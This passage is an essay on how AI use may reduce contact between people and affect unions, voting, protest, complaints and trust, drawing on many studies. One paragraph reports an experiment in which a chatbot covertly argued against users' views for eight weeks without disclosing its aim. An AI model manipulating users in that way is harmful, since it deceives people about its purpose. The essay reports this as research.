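Hotel workers in Las Vegas won terms on AI in the same year without a general strike. Their union set a strike deadline about a week before the city hosted a Formula 1 race, when empty hotels would have been unusually expensive. The contracts required advance notice of new technology and severance pay of $2,000 per year of service for workers whose jobs it eliminated. These terms make replacing workers slower and more expensive but don't prevent it.

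American video game performers struck for nearly a year and in 2025 won a contract that deals with leverage more directly. It lets them suspend their consent to the use of their digital replicas for new material during a strike. Otherwise a studio could keep producing a striking actor's lines, much like the company that loses only $250,000 a day.

None of these terms concerns contact between colleagues. They also cover unusual workers, whose audiences know their faces or whose employers can't easily postpone an event. Most office workers have no union contract that could contain such terms. In 2025 union members made up 0.8% of American employees in finance and 1.3% in professional and technical services, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Union Members* (2026). If AI reduces contact in these offices, it will mostly prevent new unions from forming, because there are few to weaken.

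### Why union membership fell

In 2025, 10.0% of all US employees belonged to a union, down from 20.1% in 1983. The rate was already about 10% in 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, so AI chatbots can't explain the decline. The 2025 figure excludes October, when a government shutdown stopped the Bureau of Labor Statistics from collecting data. *Union Membership Stagnated in 2025*, from the think tank CEPR, reports that leaving out October would have changed the rate by no more than about 0.1 percentage points in earlier years.

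The number of union members grew by about 400,000 in 2025, but employment grew too, and the membership rate rose only from 9.9% to 10.0%. This small rise is weak evidence of a recovery, although the Economic Policy Institute described the 2025 figures as breaking a decades-long decline.

Unions' long decline might be partly explained by colleagues spending less time together. Naidu cites time-use data showing that Americans aged 25 to 54 spent about two and a half hours a week with co-workers outside the workplace in the mid-1970s and just under one hour in 2012. Among private-sector workers who had not studied beyond high school, the share of friends who were also co-workers fell from 21.5% in 1986 to 16.4% in 2002, while it rose slightly among those with more education. Naidu calls the loss of social capital at work a "tentative hypothesis" and says there is not yet convincing evidence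 for it.

Lost social contact alone can't easily explain why union membership fell much further in the private sector than in the public sector. In 1983, 36.7% of public employees and 16.8% of private ones belonged to unions. By 2025 the figures were 32.9% and 5.9%. Public employees experienced the same decline in clubs and evenings with friends, yet kept most of their union membership. Their employers generally resist unions less and can't move services such as firefighting abroad. Teachers and firefighters may also know their colleagues unusually well, so the comparison doesn't rule out a role for workplace ties.

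Private employers' opposition to unions is well documented. Allwork.Space's *U.S. Employers Spent $1.7 Billion Last Year Fighting Unionization* (2026) gives the cost in its title, but wrongly says that 16.5 million Americans were union members in 2025. That figure includes 1.8 million people who are covered by a union contract but don't belong to the union. According to union filings cited by Phenomenal World (2025), Starbucks fired workers for their union sympathies at 120 stores. Firing people for organising is illegal, but the penalties are too small to deter many employers. Strong ties between workers offer little protection against such retaliation. In April 2015 Walmart closed the Pico Rivera store, citing a plumbing problem, and laid off its staff. When the store reopened six months later, the company did not rehire the most active members of the association.

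Changes in the economy have also hurt unions. American unions mostly organise one workplace at a time, so a factory's union disappears when the factory closes, even if its members are loyal. Unions therefore have to win new workplaces constantly to make up for unionised firms that shrink or close.

The law also affects how much ties between co-workers matter. In the late 1980s McDonald's refused to follow the wage agreement for hotel and restaurant workers in Denmark. Sixteen other unions then organised strikes in support. Dockworkers refused to unload its equipment, printers refused to supply its menus and cups, and builders stopped work on a new restaurant. McDonald's soon gave in. Its own staff didn't need to know each other well, because workers elsewhere put pressure on the company. US law has banned strikes of this kind since 1947, so each group of employees faces its employer largely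 alone, and their ties to each other matter more.

History also suggests that losing leverage can do workers great damage. From the late 1970s, American employers increasingly hired permanent replacements for strikers. Naidu cites research finding that strikers' wages rose after strikes before 1982 but have fallen after strikes since then. Other things changed in those years too, including competition from imports, so replacement workers may not be the whole cause. But they let companies keep operating during strikes. AI might do the same, and it could do so without a company having to find anyone willing to cross a picket line.

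The evidence suggests that law, employers and industry contributed more to union decline than the loss of ties between workers did, and that the greater danger from AI is the loss of workers' leverage. Ties still matter wherever workers have to win over their colleagues one by one, but an employer that can operate without its staff has little reason to bargain with them, even if they are close-knit.

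Predictions that technology would destroy unions have failed before. *Innovations in Collective Action in the Labor Movement* (Nahmias, 2021) quotes George Barnett, president of the American Economic Association, who in 1932 blamed changes in occupations and "technological revolutions" for the declining power of American unions. Congress protected the right to organise three years later, and membership rose sharply. But the new technology of the 1930s still needed many people to run it. In the winter of 1936–37, car workers in Flint, Michigan, shut down General Motors' plants by sitting down beside the machines, and within weeks the company recognised their union.

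## Political voice: voting, protest and being asked to take part

Workers who have lost their leverage over an employer can still turn to government, since a vote counts the same whether or not AI can do the voter's job. But nearly 90 million eligible Americans did not vote in the 2024 presidential election, according to *Perceived social contribution and its associations with political participation* (Reinhart, Turner and colleagues, 2025). People often take part in politics because of someone they know. Political scientists have measured this influence in large experiments, nearly all of them before ChatGPT, so the results show how personal contact affects political participation but not how much of that contact AI has removed.

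### How contact draws people in

In *Voice and Equality* (1995), Sidney Verba, Kay Lehman Schlozman and Henry Brady gave three reasons why people stay out of politics: they can't take part, they don't want to, or nobody asked them. Recruitment addresses the last reason. A woman who has never been to a council meeting may go because her neighbour is going and offers her a lift. If she rarely sees her neighbours, she will get fewer such offers, however much she cares about the issue.

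Social pressure affects people who already know about an election or a meeting. They vote or attend partly because a friend will ask about it afterwards or would notice if they stayed at home.

Discussion can turn private complaints into a shared demand. In the mid-1970s Carmita Wood left her job at Cornell University because a senior physicist kept groping her. The state refused her unemployment benefit, saying she had left for personal reasons. When she told other women in the town what had happened, they discovered that each of them had a similar story. They had no name for it, so they chose "sexual harassment" and called a public meeting. They could then put a shared demand to courts and legislatures, instead of each dealing separately with one man.

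These routes overlap. In *Talk Leads to Recruitment* (2007), Casey Klofstad studied first-year students whose university had randomly assigned their roommates. Those who talked about politics with their roommates became more active in civic groups, partly because the conversations led to invitations.

An AI assistant could affect all three routes at once. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT how to appeal against a parking fine instead of asking the woman next door. He doesn't hear about the residents' meeting, nobody asks him whether he went, and he doesn't find out that half the street has been fined too.

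### Who gets whom to vote

People who live together tend to vote alike, but this doesn't prove that they influence each other, because they also tend to have similar incomes, habits and views. In *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) tested for influence in homes with two registered voters. Canvassers gave whoever opened the door either an appeal to vote or a talk about recycling, chosen at random, and Nickerson then looked up whether the other resident had voted. Using the recycling talk as the comparison meant that both groups included only homes where somebody had answered the door.

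About 60% of the appeal's effect on turnout passed to the housemate who hadn't heard it. According to Wikisum's *Nickerson*, a set of student notes on the paper, the appeal raised turnout in the September 2002 primaries in Denver and Minneapolis by 9.8 percentage points among those who opened the door and by 6.0 points among their housemates. At those rates, a canvasser gains about 10 votes by speaking to 100 people who live alone and about 16 by speaking to 100 people who live in couples. The experiment doesn't show whether housemates felt pressure or just accepted a lift to the polling station. Nickerson's result shows how strongly people who live together can influence each other's voting, but it doesn't show that AI threatens this influence, since couples will probably still notice which of them has voted however much they use ChatGPT.

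In *Social Pressure And Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) tested how pressure from neighbours affects turnout. Before Michigan's August 2006 primary, they posted one of four letters to each of about 80,000 households and nothing to another 100,000. Turnout was 29.7% in the households that got no letter. J-PAL, a research centre at MIT, reports in its summary *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States* that turnout rose with the amount of pressure in the letter.

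| What the letter contained | Rise in turnout, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| An appeal to civic duty | 1.8 |
| The appeal, and a notice that researchers were studying the household's voting | 2.5 |
| The appeal, and the household's own voting record | 4.9 |
| The appeal, and the neighbours' voting records as well | 8.1 |

The last two letters also warned that another letter would follow after the election, showing who had voted. The researchers estimated that each extra vote from the neighbours letter cost $1.93, compared with about $20 for canvassing in person. The letter's effect persisted in three of the next four elections. Many recipients phoned the senders to ask them never to write again.

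Strangers produced this effect by post, so social pressure evidently doesn't require friendship. A campaign could use similar letters to replace contact displaced by AI, if voters would put up with them. But the letters presumably worked because people cared what their neighbours thought, and the researchers didn't test whether they would work as well in a street where nobody knew anyone. J-PAL reports that in another experiment, turnout rose modestly when people were told that someone would ask them afterwards whether they had voted. People disliked both admitting that they hadn't voted and lying about it. Someone who spends most evenings talking to a chatbot has fewer people who might ask whether they voted.

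The largest experiments took place on Facebook. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues ran an experiment on 61 million users to test messages encouraging people to vote. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) estimates that the messages directly led about 60,000 more people to vote, and indirectly led about 280,000 more to vote by way of their friends. When the team repeated the experiment in 2012, the estimates were 90,000 and 180,000.

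The influence spread only between close friends, who interacted often on Facebook and probably knew each other offline. In 2012, each close friend who saw a banner about the election raised a person's chance of voting by 0.10 percentage points. People had about five close friends each, so the combined effect comes to about 0.5 points, about twice the 0.24 points they gained from seeing the messages themselves. This direct effect is uncertain, because it was distinguishable from chance only after the researchers accounted for whether people had voted in 2010.

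Close friends therefore seem to influence whether a person votes more than acquaintances do, and AI companions compete most directly with close friendships. But these effects are very small, so a person would have to lose many friends before the loss of their influence made much difference to whether she voted.

### Why some students kept marching

A protest movement needs people to keep turning up, whereas voting takes an hour every few years. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2021) studied what makes people keep protesting. Opponents of authoritarian rule marched through Hong Kong every 1 July. In 2017 the researchers offered randomly chosen university students HK$350, about US$45, to help estimate the size of the crowd, which they could do only by attending. Some of the other students received a similar offer to count metro passengers, so that the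 payment alone would not explain any difference between the groups.

The researchers also varied how many participants received the offer in each group of students taking the same subject in the same year. In some groups nobody or just one participant received it, and in others half or three quarters did. They followed 849 students for a year.

In 2017 the offer raised attendance by about 10 percentage points, from around 1%, regardless of how many classmates had received it. In 2018 nobody received an offer, yet attendance was still about 5 points higher among those who had received one the year before. This later increase depended heavily on how many classmates had also received the offer. It was about 8 points where three quarters of participants had received it and about 3 points where half had. A student who had been the only one in the group to receive it was, if anything, less likely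 to march again.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that students who marched together made friends with other politically active people, who then made the next march easier and more enjoyable. In the groups with the most offers, over 40% of the students who had received one and planned to march in 2018 actually did, the highest rate in the study. But the researchers estimate that new friendships increased slightly more in groups where half the students had received the offer than where three quarters had, although attendance rose more in the groups with more offers. They also asked about friendships only after the 2018 march, so some may have begun at that march.

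The results don't support the idea that contact with protesters is enough to recruit people. Students who received no offer were no more likely to march when many of their classmates did. An earlier experiment by the same team found that students were less inclined to go when they expected a larger public turnout, contrary to the assumption in threshold models. People kept marching because they had gone along with others they knew.

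An AI chatbot that persuades people one at a time might draw a crowd to one protest, much as the payments did, but most of those people might not return the following year. A chatbot that put twenty students from the same course in touch before the march might bring more of them back. Noam Yuchtman, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that social media might help hold such groups together, although the experiment hadn't tested this.

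### What Chinese censors deleted

Governments that fear protest must choose which kinds of speech to suppress. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, used the censors' choices to infer what the Chinese authorities feared. During the first half of 2011, their software collected posts from 1,382 Chinese websites before censors could read them, then later checked which had disappeared.

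The researchers compared two explanations for the deletions. Censors trying to protect the state's reputation would delete criticism, while censors trying to prevent collective action would delete posts about events that might bring out a crowd, whatever the posts said about the government. The researchers found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified the event behind each. When the event could lead to collective action, the share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points. It fell by 1 point in bursts about government policy and by 4 points in bursts about other news.

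The censors let through scathing attacks on officials but removed posts on both sides when a protest was under way. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a false rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy it in Zhejiang province. Censors heavily censored posts about the rumour, although it had nothing to do with the state. On one local website, they also removed every post supporting an environmental campaigner whom the central government supported. King and colleagues think they did this because he had a record of organising people.

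This evidence is strong on what the censors deleted but weaker on what China's leaders intended. The researchers couldn't measure arrests, threats or what people were too frightened to write, and China has tightened its censorship since 2011. Still, officials with much to lose seem to have worried more about citizens finding one another than about citizens being angry. Anger expressed only to a chatbot would trouble them even less than a critical post, because no other citizen reads it.

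### Lonely voters and absent members

Experiments can show that contact can raise participation, but not whether people who have less contact in ordinary life vote less. Researchers have to use surveys to study that, and most of these surveys measure loneliness.

Langenkamp (2021), in *Lonely Hearts, Empty Booths?*, analysed surveys of 1,641 people in Germany and 1,431 in the Netherlands. For each additional standard deviation of loneliness, people in Germany were 4.1 percentage points less likely to say they had voted, and people in the Netherlands were 1.7 points less likely. A weaker sense that voting is a duty accounted for a little over a fifth of this link. How often people met their friends made no significant difference to whether they voted in either country, but membership of a club or other organisation made a difference of about 5 points in the Netherlands.

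A much larger study, *Populism and Layers of Social Belonging* (Langenkamp and Bienstman, 2022), also found a small link between social contact and voting, using surveys of about 100,000 people in 25 European countries. People with one standard deviation more social contact were 0.8 percentage points more likely to vote, which amounts to a gap of about 3 points between those with the least contact and those with the most. Members of a union, religious community or other voluntary organisation were 7.2 points more likely to vote than non-members. Neither figure shows cause, because people who socialise more or join organisations may be more likely to vote anyway.

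These numbers allow a rough guess at how much AI might affect turnout by reducing contact. When Zhao and colleagues' participants gave up AI for two weeks, their in-person interaction rose by 0.18 standard deviations. If contact affects voting as much as the European surveys suggest, by 0.8 percentage points per standard deviation, regular AI use would lower a person's chance of voting by about 0.14 points. If a quarter of adults used AI that much, overall turnout would fall by less than 0.04 points, or about one adult in 2,800. Nobody could detect such a small change in election results, but it could matter in a very close race. In 2000, 537 votes out of nearly six million decided Florida, and with it the presidency. The estimate combines an American experiment with a European correlation, so only its rough size is meaningful. It would be larger if AI also kept people from joining organisations,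 but nobody has yet measured whether it does.

Bae (2025), in *Three Essays on the Political Consequences of Loneliness*, found that lonely Americans were less likely to vote but more likely to protest, sign petitions and boycott products. In Britain, persistently lonely people were about 3 percentage points less likely to vote. *Volunteering and political participation are differentially associated with eudaimonic and social well-being* reports that politically active Europeans were on average lonelier and felt less supported. Isolation may give people more to protest about, or activism may strain friendships. Either way, a rise in loneliness wouldn't necessarily make the public less politically active.

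Loneliness and weak social ties might affect which parties people support. *Loneliness is positively associated with populist radical right support* (2025) reports 15 tests on Dutch data from 2008 to 2023. Lonelier people were more likely to favour the populist radical right in all 15, and the link was statistically significant in 11. Among eight other countries, the link was significant only in Denmark, but the samples from these countries were too small to detect modest effects reliably. Langenkamp and Bienstman found that people with weaker social ties were slightly more likely to vote for right-wing populists on all four of their measures. Only two of those measures, contact with others and membership of organisations, showed the same link for left-wing populists.

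*Population health, not individual health, drives support for populist parties* found that people in poorer health were more likely to support populists than healthier people were. But it also followed the same people over time and found that their support didn't change as their health did. The same could be true of loneliness, which is a reason for caution about all these comparisons.

AI might also make people less politically active if others stop asking them for help and they feel less useful as a result. A retired electrician whose neighbours ask him about their fuses has regular proof that he is useful, and he loses it if they ask ChatGPT instead. Reinhart and colleagues asked 1,049 Americans before the 2024 election whether they felt they had something valuable to give to society. For each additional point on a seven-point scale, the odds that someone intended to vote were about 58%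 higher. In a separate survey from 1996, people who felt they contributed more also gave more money and time to political causes. The evidence that feeling useful increases participation is thin. About 95% of the 2024 sample intended to vote, so the result depends on around 50 people who didn't, and political activity may make people feel useful rather than the other way round.

### Chatbots as political advisers and canvassers

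In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 21% of American adults said they had used AI, or planned to, to learn about a candidate or ballot issue before the midterm elections. This use displaces human contact if they would otherwise have talked to someone, such as a relative who follows politics, but not if they would have read a leaflet. In that lost conversation, the relative might also have asked whether they were going to vote.

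In randomised trials, Luettgau and colleagues found that researching political issues with a chatbot taught British adults about as much as an ordinary web search did (*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, 2025). People who find politics confusing, or who are embarrassed to ask a friend a basic question, might gain more from a chatbot than the average participant did.

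AI can also do some of a canvasser's work. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues, from the AI Security Institute and Oxford, reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donation result matters more here because it shows that AI can get people to act as well as change their minds. A campaign with few volunteers could use AI to recruit supporters who would otherwise never hear from anyone, though its better-funded opponents could do the same.

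Covert persuasion seems to work much less well than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (November 2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla describe an experiment with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, a chatbot argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up, without revealing its aim. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly. One likely reason is that people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot unless they mean to, so the covert arguments had few chances to work. The finding is reassuring about secret manipulation, at least on one issue over two months, but a company that controls what its chatbot argues could still influence a great many people who choose to talk politics with it.

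None of these findings shows that AI can replace the influence of friends and housemates. Changing someone's opinion on a policy is different from getting them to vote, and a donor can give money without waiting to see who else will. The Facebook experiments suggest that most of the additional votes came from people influencing their friends. No published trial appears to have tested whether a chatbot that persuades someone to vote also raises turnout among their housemates, as canvassing did in Nickerson's experiment. Repeating his experiment with a chatbot in place of the canvasser would test this.

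### Do chatbots weaken movements?

Two essays argue that AI harms political life in ways that studies of turnout would miss. In *AI Emotional Dependency and the Quiet Erosion of Democratic Life*, De Alencar (2025), a lawyer who specialises in AI, argues that a companion never contradicts its user, who therefore loses the habit of dealing with people who are different or difficult. Since democracy depends on citizens who can listen and negotiate, she expects public debate and collective action to suffer. She sees the same retreat from shared life in religion, citing a Swiss church that installed an AI Jesus in a confessional.

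De Alencar offers no measurements of civic engagement, and her premise is too strong. Companies have commercial reasons to make chatbots agreeable, but the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against its users and changed some of their minds. She also assumes that people with more practice at disagreeing are more willing to act, which may not be true. In *Hearing the Other Side* (2006), the political scientist Diana Mutz found that Americans who talked politics with people they disagreed with understood opposing views better but took less part in politics, partly because they wanted to avoid conflict with those people. Someone who avoids arguments with relatives by talking to an agreeable AI companion might therefore understand opposing views less well but be no less likely to join a march.

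*Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys*, an April 2026 essay in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, argues that struggles against oppression begin when people reflect critically on their own experience, and that they will do less of this if they leave the thinking to chatbots that flatter them. As evidence, it cites "cognitive debt", a term from *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), an MIT experiment in which 54 people wrote essays while researchers recorded their brain activity. Those who used ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain regions and remembered less of what they had written. These findings are a reason to worry about how students learn to write, but the experiment didn't test how people judge their own working conditions or decide whether to protest.

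The essay is right that movements often start with people rethinking what has happened to them, but a chatbot can help with that too. A woman in Carmita Wood's position today could describe the physicist's behaviour to an AI assistant and learn within seconds that it has a name, that it is illegal and how to report it. She would have much better advice than Wood had, but she wouldn't learn that he had done the same to the woman in the next office.

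### Whether individual complaints add up

AI seems to help people complain. In *The Adoption and Efficacy of Large Language Models*, Shin, Kim and Shin (2023) analysed more than a million complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which passes them on to banks and lenders. Complaints probably written with AI were more likely to result in a refund or other relief, and the researchers' experiments suggest that clearer, more persuasive writing was part of the reason. In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang and colleagues (2025) estimate that about 18% of the text in such complaints involved AI by late 2024. People who write poorly or can't afford a lawyer probably have the most to gain.

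When AI makes complaining easier, the person complaining gains influence, but citizens as a group needn't. Officials pay attention to letters partly because writing one takes effort, so a hundred letters suggest a hundred voters who care. When AI removes the effort, officials learn less from each letter. Kreps and Kriner (2023), in *The potential impact of emerging technologies on democratic representation*, sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by an early language model. Legislators answered the model's emails almost as often as the students', with a gap of less than two percentage points. They apparently couldn't tell the difference, and once they know that, they may give less weight to all their mail. Counting complaints doesn't solve the problem. In 2021, one person made more than 12,000 noise complaints about Dublin Airport, about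 90% of the total.

Successful individual complaints can also undermine a joint demand. In the building with the broken boiler, a letter to the landlord needed twelve signatures from twenty tenants. Suppose AI helps nine of them write such good complaints that the landlord gives each a £100 discount to keep quiet. Only eleven tenants are left to sign, so the boiler stays broken. The nine have each gained £100, less than the £300 a working boiler was worth, and the other eleven have gained nothing.

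Complaints have more force when someone collects them and notices what they have in common. A regulator, journalist or union can do this, and AI could help them search a million complaints for a pattern. But those who complain may need to find one another first. From 1999 the British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls in branches where no money was missing. Helpline staff often told branch managers that nobody else had the problem. Many managers paid the difference from their own savings, and courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offences.

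In 2009 the magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven Post Office branch managers, and later that year a group of managers met in a village hall in Warwickshire and started a campaign. Ten years later, 555 managers won in the High Court. If each of them had had a good AI assistant in 2005, they would have written far better letters to the Post Office. The company running the assistant would have had hundreds of nearly identical complaints, but unless it told someone, each manager could still have believed that nobody else had the problem.

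## Trust in other people and in institutions

The branch managers who met in the Warwickshire village hall had good reason to distrust the Post Office, but they could not have started a campaign without trusting one another. If AI reduces contact between people, it could weaken their trust in people they know, in strangers or in institutions, and the evidence differs for each.

### Three kinds of trust

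In *Three forms of trust and their association*, Newton and Zmerli (2011) distinguish trust in particular people, such as relatives and neighbours, from generalised trust and from trust in political institutions. They used the World Values Survey, in which people in dozens of countries answer the same questions.

| Kind of trust | What surveys typically ask | What it looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in known people | How much do you trust your family, your neighbours and people you know personally? | Leaving a spare key next door |
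| Generalised trust | Can most people be trusted, or do you need to be very careful? | Buying a used bicycle from a stranger |
| Institutional trust | How much confidence do you have in the courts, the police and parliament? | Reporting a burglary and expecting an investigation |

Nearly everyone trusts somebody, but generalised trust is much rarer. In the survey's 2000 round, only eight of 93 countries had a majority who said that most people can be trusted. The question is also vague, and people in some countries seem to take "most people" to mean their own acquaintances, which makes them look more trusting of strangers than they are.

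Newton and Zmerli found that people who trust strangers almost always trust the people they know, while many who trust their neighbours don't trust strangers. Both kinds of trust also seemed necessary for trust in political institutions, though neither guaranteed it. Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show which kind of trust came first.

Unionising a workplace depends mainly on workers' trust in people they know, such as the colleague who hands them a union card. Generalised trust matters more when strangers have to cooperate, for example by paying taxes they could evade.

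### Whether joining in makes people trusting

Putnam (1995) argued in the article "Bowling Alone" that people learn trust by cooperating. For example, the members of a choir might take turns collecting money for a coach trip. Each treasurer could keep some of it, but the others would find out and never trust that person again. After several treasurers have been honest, members come to expect honesty from each other. According to Putnam, people in such networks then extend this expectation to others, which makes it easier for a whole town to cooperate and for its government to work well.

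Putnam's main evidence that civic life produces good institutions came from a 20-year study of Italy's regional governments, which had the same structure on paper but performed very differently. The effective ones were in regions where people voted, read newspapers and belonged to choral societies and football clubs. These civic traditions were older than the regional governments, so the governments can't have created them. But earlier rulers might have, in which case good institutions could have produced the civic life.

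It is doubtful that trust learned in a choir extends to everyone else. A singer who has watched thirty members handle money honestly has learned about people who chose to join a choir and expect to meet again next week, but much less about a stranger selling a bicycle.

The political scientist Eric Uslaner argues that people learn generalised trust from their parents, as part of an optimistic outlook, and that it changes little afterwards. In his view, joining a choir can teach someone which singers are reliable but not whether to trust strangers. Bo Rothstein and Dietlind Stolle, also political scientists, argue that trust in strangers comes largely from fair institutions. If police officers and officials treat people honestly and punish cheats whoever they are, citizens can reasonably assume that most people behave well. If a clerk demands a bribe, citizens learn that people gain from dishonesty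 and expect it from others too.

Surveys that question the same people repeatedly can help test these theories. If Putnam is right, people should become more trusting after they join an association. If Uslaner is right, joiners should already have been more trusting before they joined. Rothstein and Stolle's theory predicts that a person's confidence in the courts or police will change before their trust in strangers does.

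Van Ingen and Bekkers (2015), in *Generalized trust through civic engagement?*, used five national panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly. Members of associations were more trusting than other people, but mostly because trusting people were more likely to join. Joining had a very small effect on trust or no detectable effect, and the small effects didn't last. The type of organisation made no difference. A one-off survey could overstate the effect of joining. Suppose 45% of choir members trust most people, compared with 30% of non-members. Choirs would appear to add 15 percentage points, but if 44% of the members already trusted most people before joining, the choir added only one.

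In British surveys from 1998 to 2008, people's trust in strangers depended little on how well connected they were to friends or organisations. The result for friends is more relevant to AI companions.

These studies can't rule out an effect on whole communities. If a town's clubs make everyone more honest, people who never join will also have reason to trust their neighbours, and comparing joiners with non-joiners will miss the effect. Social scientists call this the rainmaker effect, because rain also falls on people who did nothing to bring it. Newton and Zmerli found patterns across countries that fit this idea, though countries with many clubs also tend to be richer and better governed. In Indonesia, villages that received more television channels had fewer active groups and lower trust, which is another reason not to dismiss community-wide effects.

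The evidence for Rothstein and Stolle's theory is somewhat better. Two Danish surveys followed people for up to 18 years, and those with more confidence in state institutions later became more trusting of others. The same person's trust in strangers also rose and fell with their confidence in institutions, which is hard to explain if childhood fixes that trust permanently. The effect was modest. In one survey, which scored both kinds of trust from 0 to 1, moving from 0.6 to 0.8 in institutional trust (roughly from the bottom quarter of Danes to the top quarter) predicted a later rise of 0.03 in generalised trust.

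The effect of trust in strangers on trust in institutions was typically about half as large as the effect in the other direction, and often indistinguishable from zero. But this difference could be due to chance, and more than half of the participants dropped out. Dutch and Swiss surveys have since supported the Danish result.

If AI leads people to leave clubs or see friends less, their trust in strangers will probably not fall much. How fairly institutions treat them may matter more. A benefits office that uses AI to pay claims correctly and on time could make people more trusting even if they never speak to a clerk, while one whose software wrongly accuses them of fraud could make them less trusting.

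### A football league after a war

People choose which groups to join, which weakens surveys of joiners, but experiments can avoid this problem. In *Building social cohesion between Christians and Muslims through soccer in post-ISIS Iraq*, Mousa assigned teammates at random. In 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State had driven about 100,000 Christians from their homes around Mosul, and many of them believed that Muslim neighbours had helped it. Mousa recruited 42 amateur Christian teams for two-month leagues and gave each team three extra players. Half of the teams received Muslims, who had also fled Islamic State, and half received more Christians.

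Playing with Muslims changed how the Christian players behaved towards Muslims in football. They were 13 percentage points more likely to sign up for a mixed team the following season. They were also 26 points more likely to vote for a Muslim from another team to win a sportsmanship prize, so the change reached beyond their own teammates. Six months later, they were 49 points more likely to train with Muslims every week. Some of this was habit, since many kept playing with the same people, but 15% of the mixed teams had recruited Muslims from other teams or from the neighbourhood.

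Mousa found no clear change in behaviour towards Muslims outside football. She gave every player an $8 voucher for a restaurant in Mosul, a mostly Muslim city 40 minutes' drive away, and invited them all to a mixed dinner. Players from mixed teams were not detectably more likely to use the voucher or come to the dinner. They were also no more willing to trust a Muslim to collect money on their behalf.

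These tests were harder than the football ones. Voting for an opponent is easy, while driving to Mosul takes petrol and, for someone who fled the area, courage. War also makes trust in strangers unusually hard to rebuild, so contact might build more trust in a peaceful town. Players on mixed teams that reached the final did behave better towards Muslim strangers, but Mousa had not planned that comparison in advance, and with only a few finalists the difference could be due to chance.

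In the experiment, cooperation taught people to trust those they played with and against, but there is little sign that it taught them to trust strangers. This still suggests that Putnam is right about the first kind of trust and too optimistic about the second. Trust between people who have worked together may be enough for organising. Employees who build a website or run a ward together could learn to rely on each other across religious or ethnic lines. If they each take problems to an AI assistant instead, they have fewer chances to find out who is reliable, even if their answers to a survey question about whether "most people" can be trusted stay the same.

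### The clubs that helped the Nazi Party

Even where social ties do help people act together, the result may be bad for democracy. Germany in the 1920s had many singing societies, gymnastics clubs and pigeon breeders' associations. Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth (2017), in *Bowling for Fascism*, counted the associations in 229 German towns and cities and compared them with Nazi Party membership records. People joined the party faster in places with more associations per person, and at least 15% faster in those one standard deviation above the average.

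Between January 1925 and January 1933, about 35 people per 1,000 joined the Nazi Party in German towns with above-median numbers of clubs, compared with about 28 per 1,000 in other towns, a difference of 27%. Party membership also predicted votes for the party. Clubs gave Nazi members an audience and made the party seem respectable, since the person recommending it might be a friend from the choir. The link between clubs and party membership was strongest in the 1920s, when the party was small and most Germans would not otherwise have met a member.

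Support for the Nazis might have led people to found or join clubs, rather than clubs helping the party grow. To check this, Satyanath and colleagues used the number of associations in the 1860s, long before the party existed, and again found that people joined the party faster where clubs had been common. Many of the older clubs had democratic origins. Towns that took part in the Democratic Congresses of 1848, where delegates called for universal human rights, still had more associations in the 1920s. This makes it unlikely that local support for extremism explains both the clubs and the party's growth, although other lasting differences between towns could have affected both.

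Chess clubs and similar associations predicted faster entry, as nationalist and exclusive groups did. These clubs bring together people from different backgrounds, which Putnam had thought should make them good for democracy.

The result depended on how stable the state government was. Satyanath and colleagues measured stability in each German state mainly by how long governments and parties stayed in office, and treated Prussia separately because it contained about half of the towns.

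| Where the towns were | Towns | Change in party entry for each standard deviation more clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Less stable states | 58 | +0.44 standard deviations |
| More stable states, excluding Prussia | 48 | About zero |
| Prussia | 119 | +0.14, which could be chance |

The researchers conclude that working institutions can limit the harm that social ties can do. That is plausible, but firm policing may explain part of the difference between states with stable and less stable governments. Prussia's ministers, for example, banned Nazi rallies and uniforms and for long periods stopped Hitler from speaking there. There were also few states to compare. Regional stability could protect democracy only while the national government allowed it, and in July 1932 the German chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed the Prussian government by decree.

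These findings contradict the theory that isolated people, cut off from traditional communities, were the natural followers of dictators. The philosopher Hannah Arendt made a version of this argument in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951). The findings are compatible with the Dutch surveys in which lonely people were more likely to favour the populist radical right, because the two measure different things. People can sympathise with a party while alone at home, but to grow from a few thousand members, a party needs people who will bring their friends to a meeting.

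A general loss of contact between people would make it harder for unions and residents' associations to recruit, but also for a party that wants to abolish elections. The effect on democracy would depend on whether the party or the civic groups relied more on personal ties, and on whether courts and governments could restrain the extremists.

### Trust in chatbots and in officials

AI might also affect institutional trust by giving people something else to rely on. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, surveyed about 1,058 people in 70 countries. It found that 50% trusted their chatbot to act in their best interest, and 38% thought AI would make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives.

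Another figure from the Collective Intelligence Project's repeated Global Dialogues surveys has been reported in two ways. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58% trust their chatbot to act in their best interests, compared with 28% for elected officials. The second version doesn't imply the first. If people either trust something or don't, between 30% and 58% trust their chatbot but not their officials, depending on how many trust both.

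The survey covered a thousand people across 70 countries, an average of about 15 per country, which is too few to reveal much about any one country. Participants also answered through an AI-assisted system, which people who dislike AI may have avoided.

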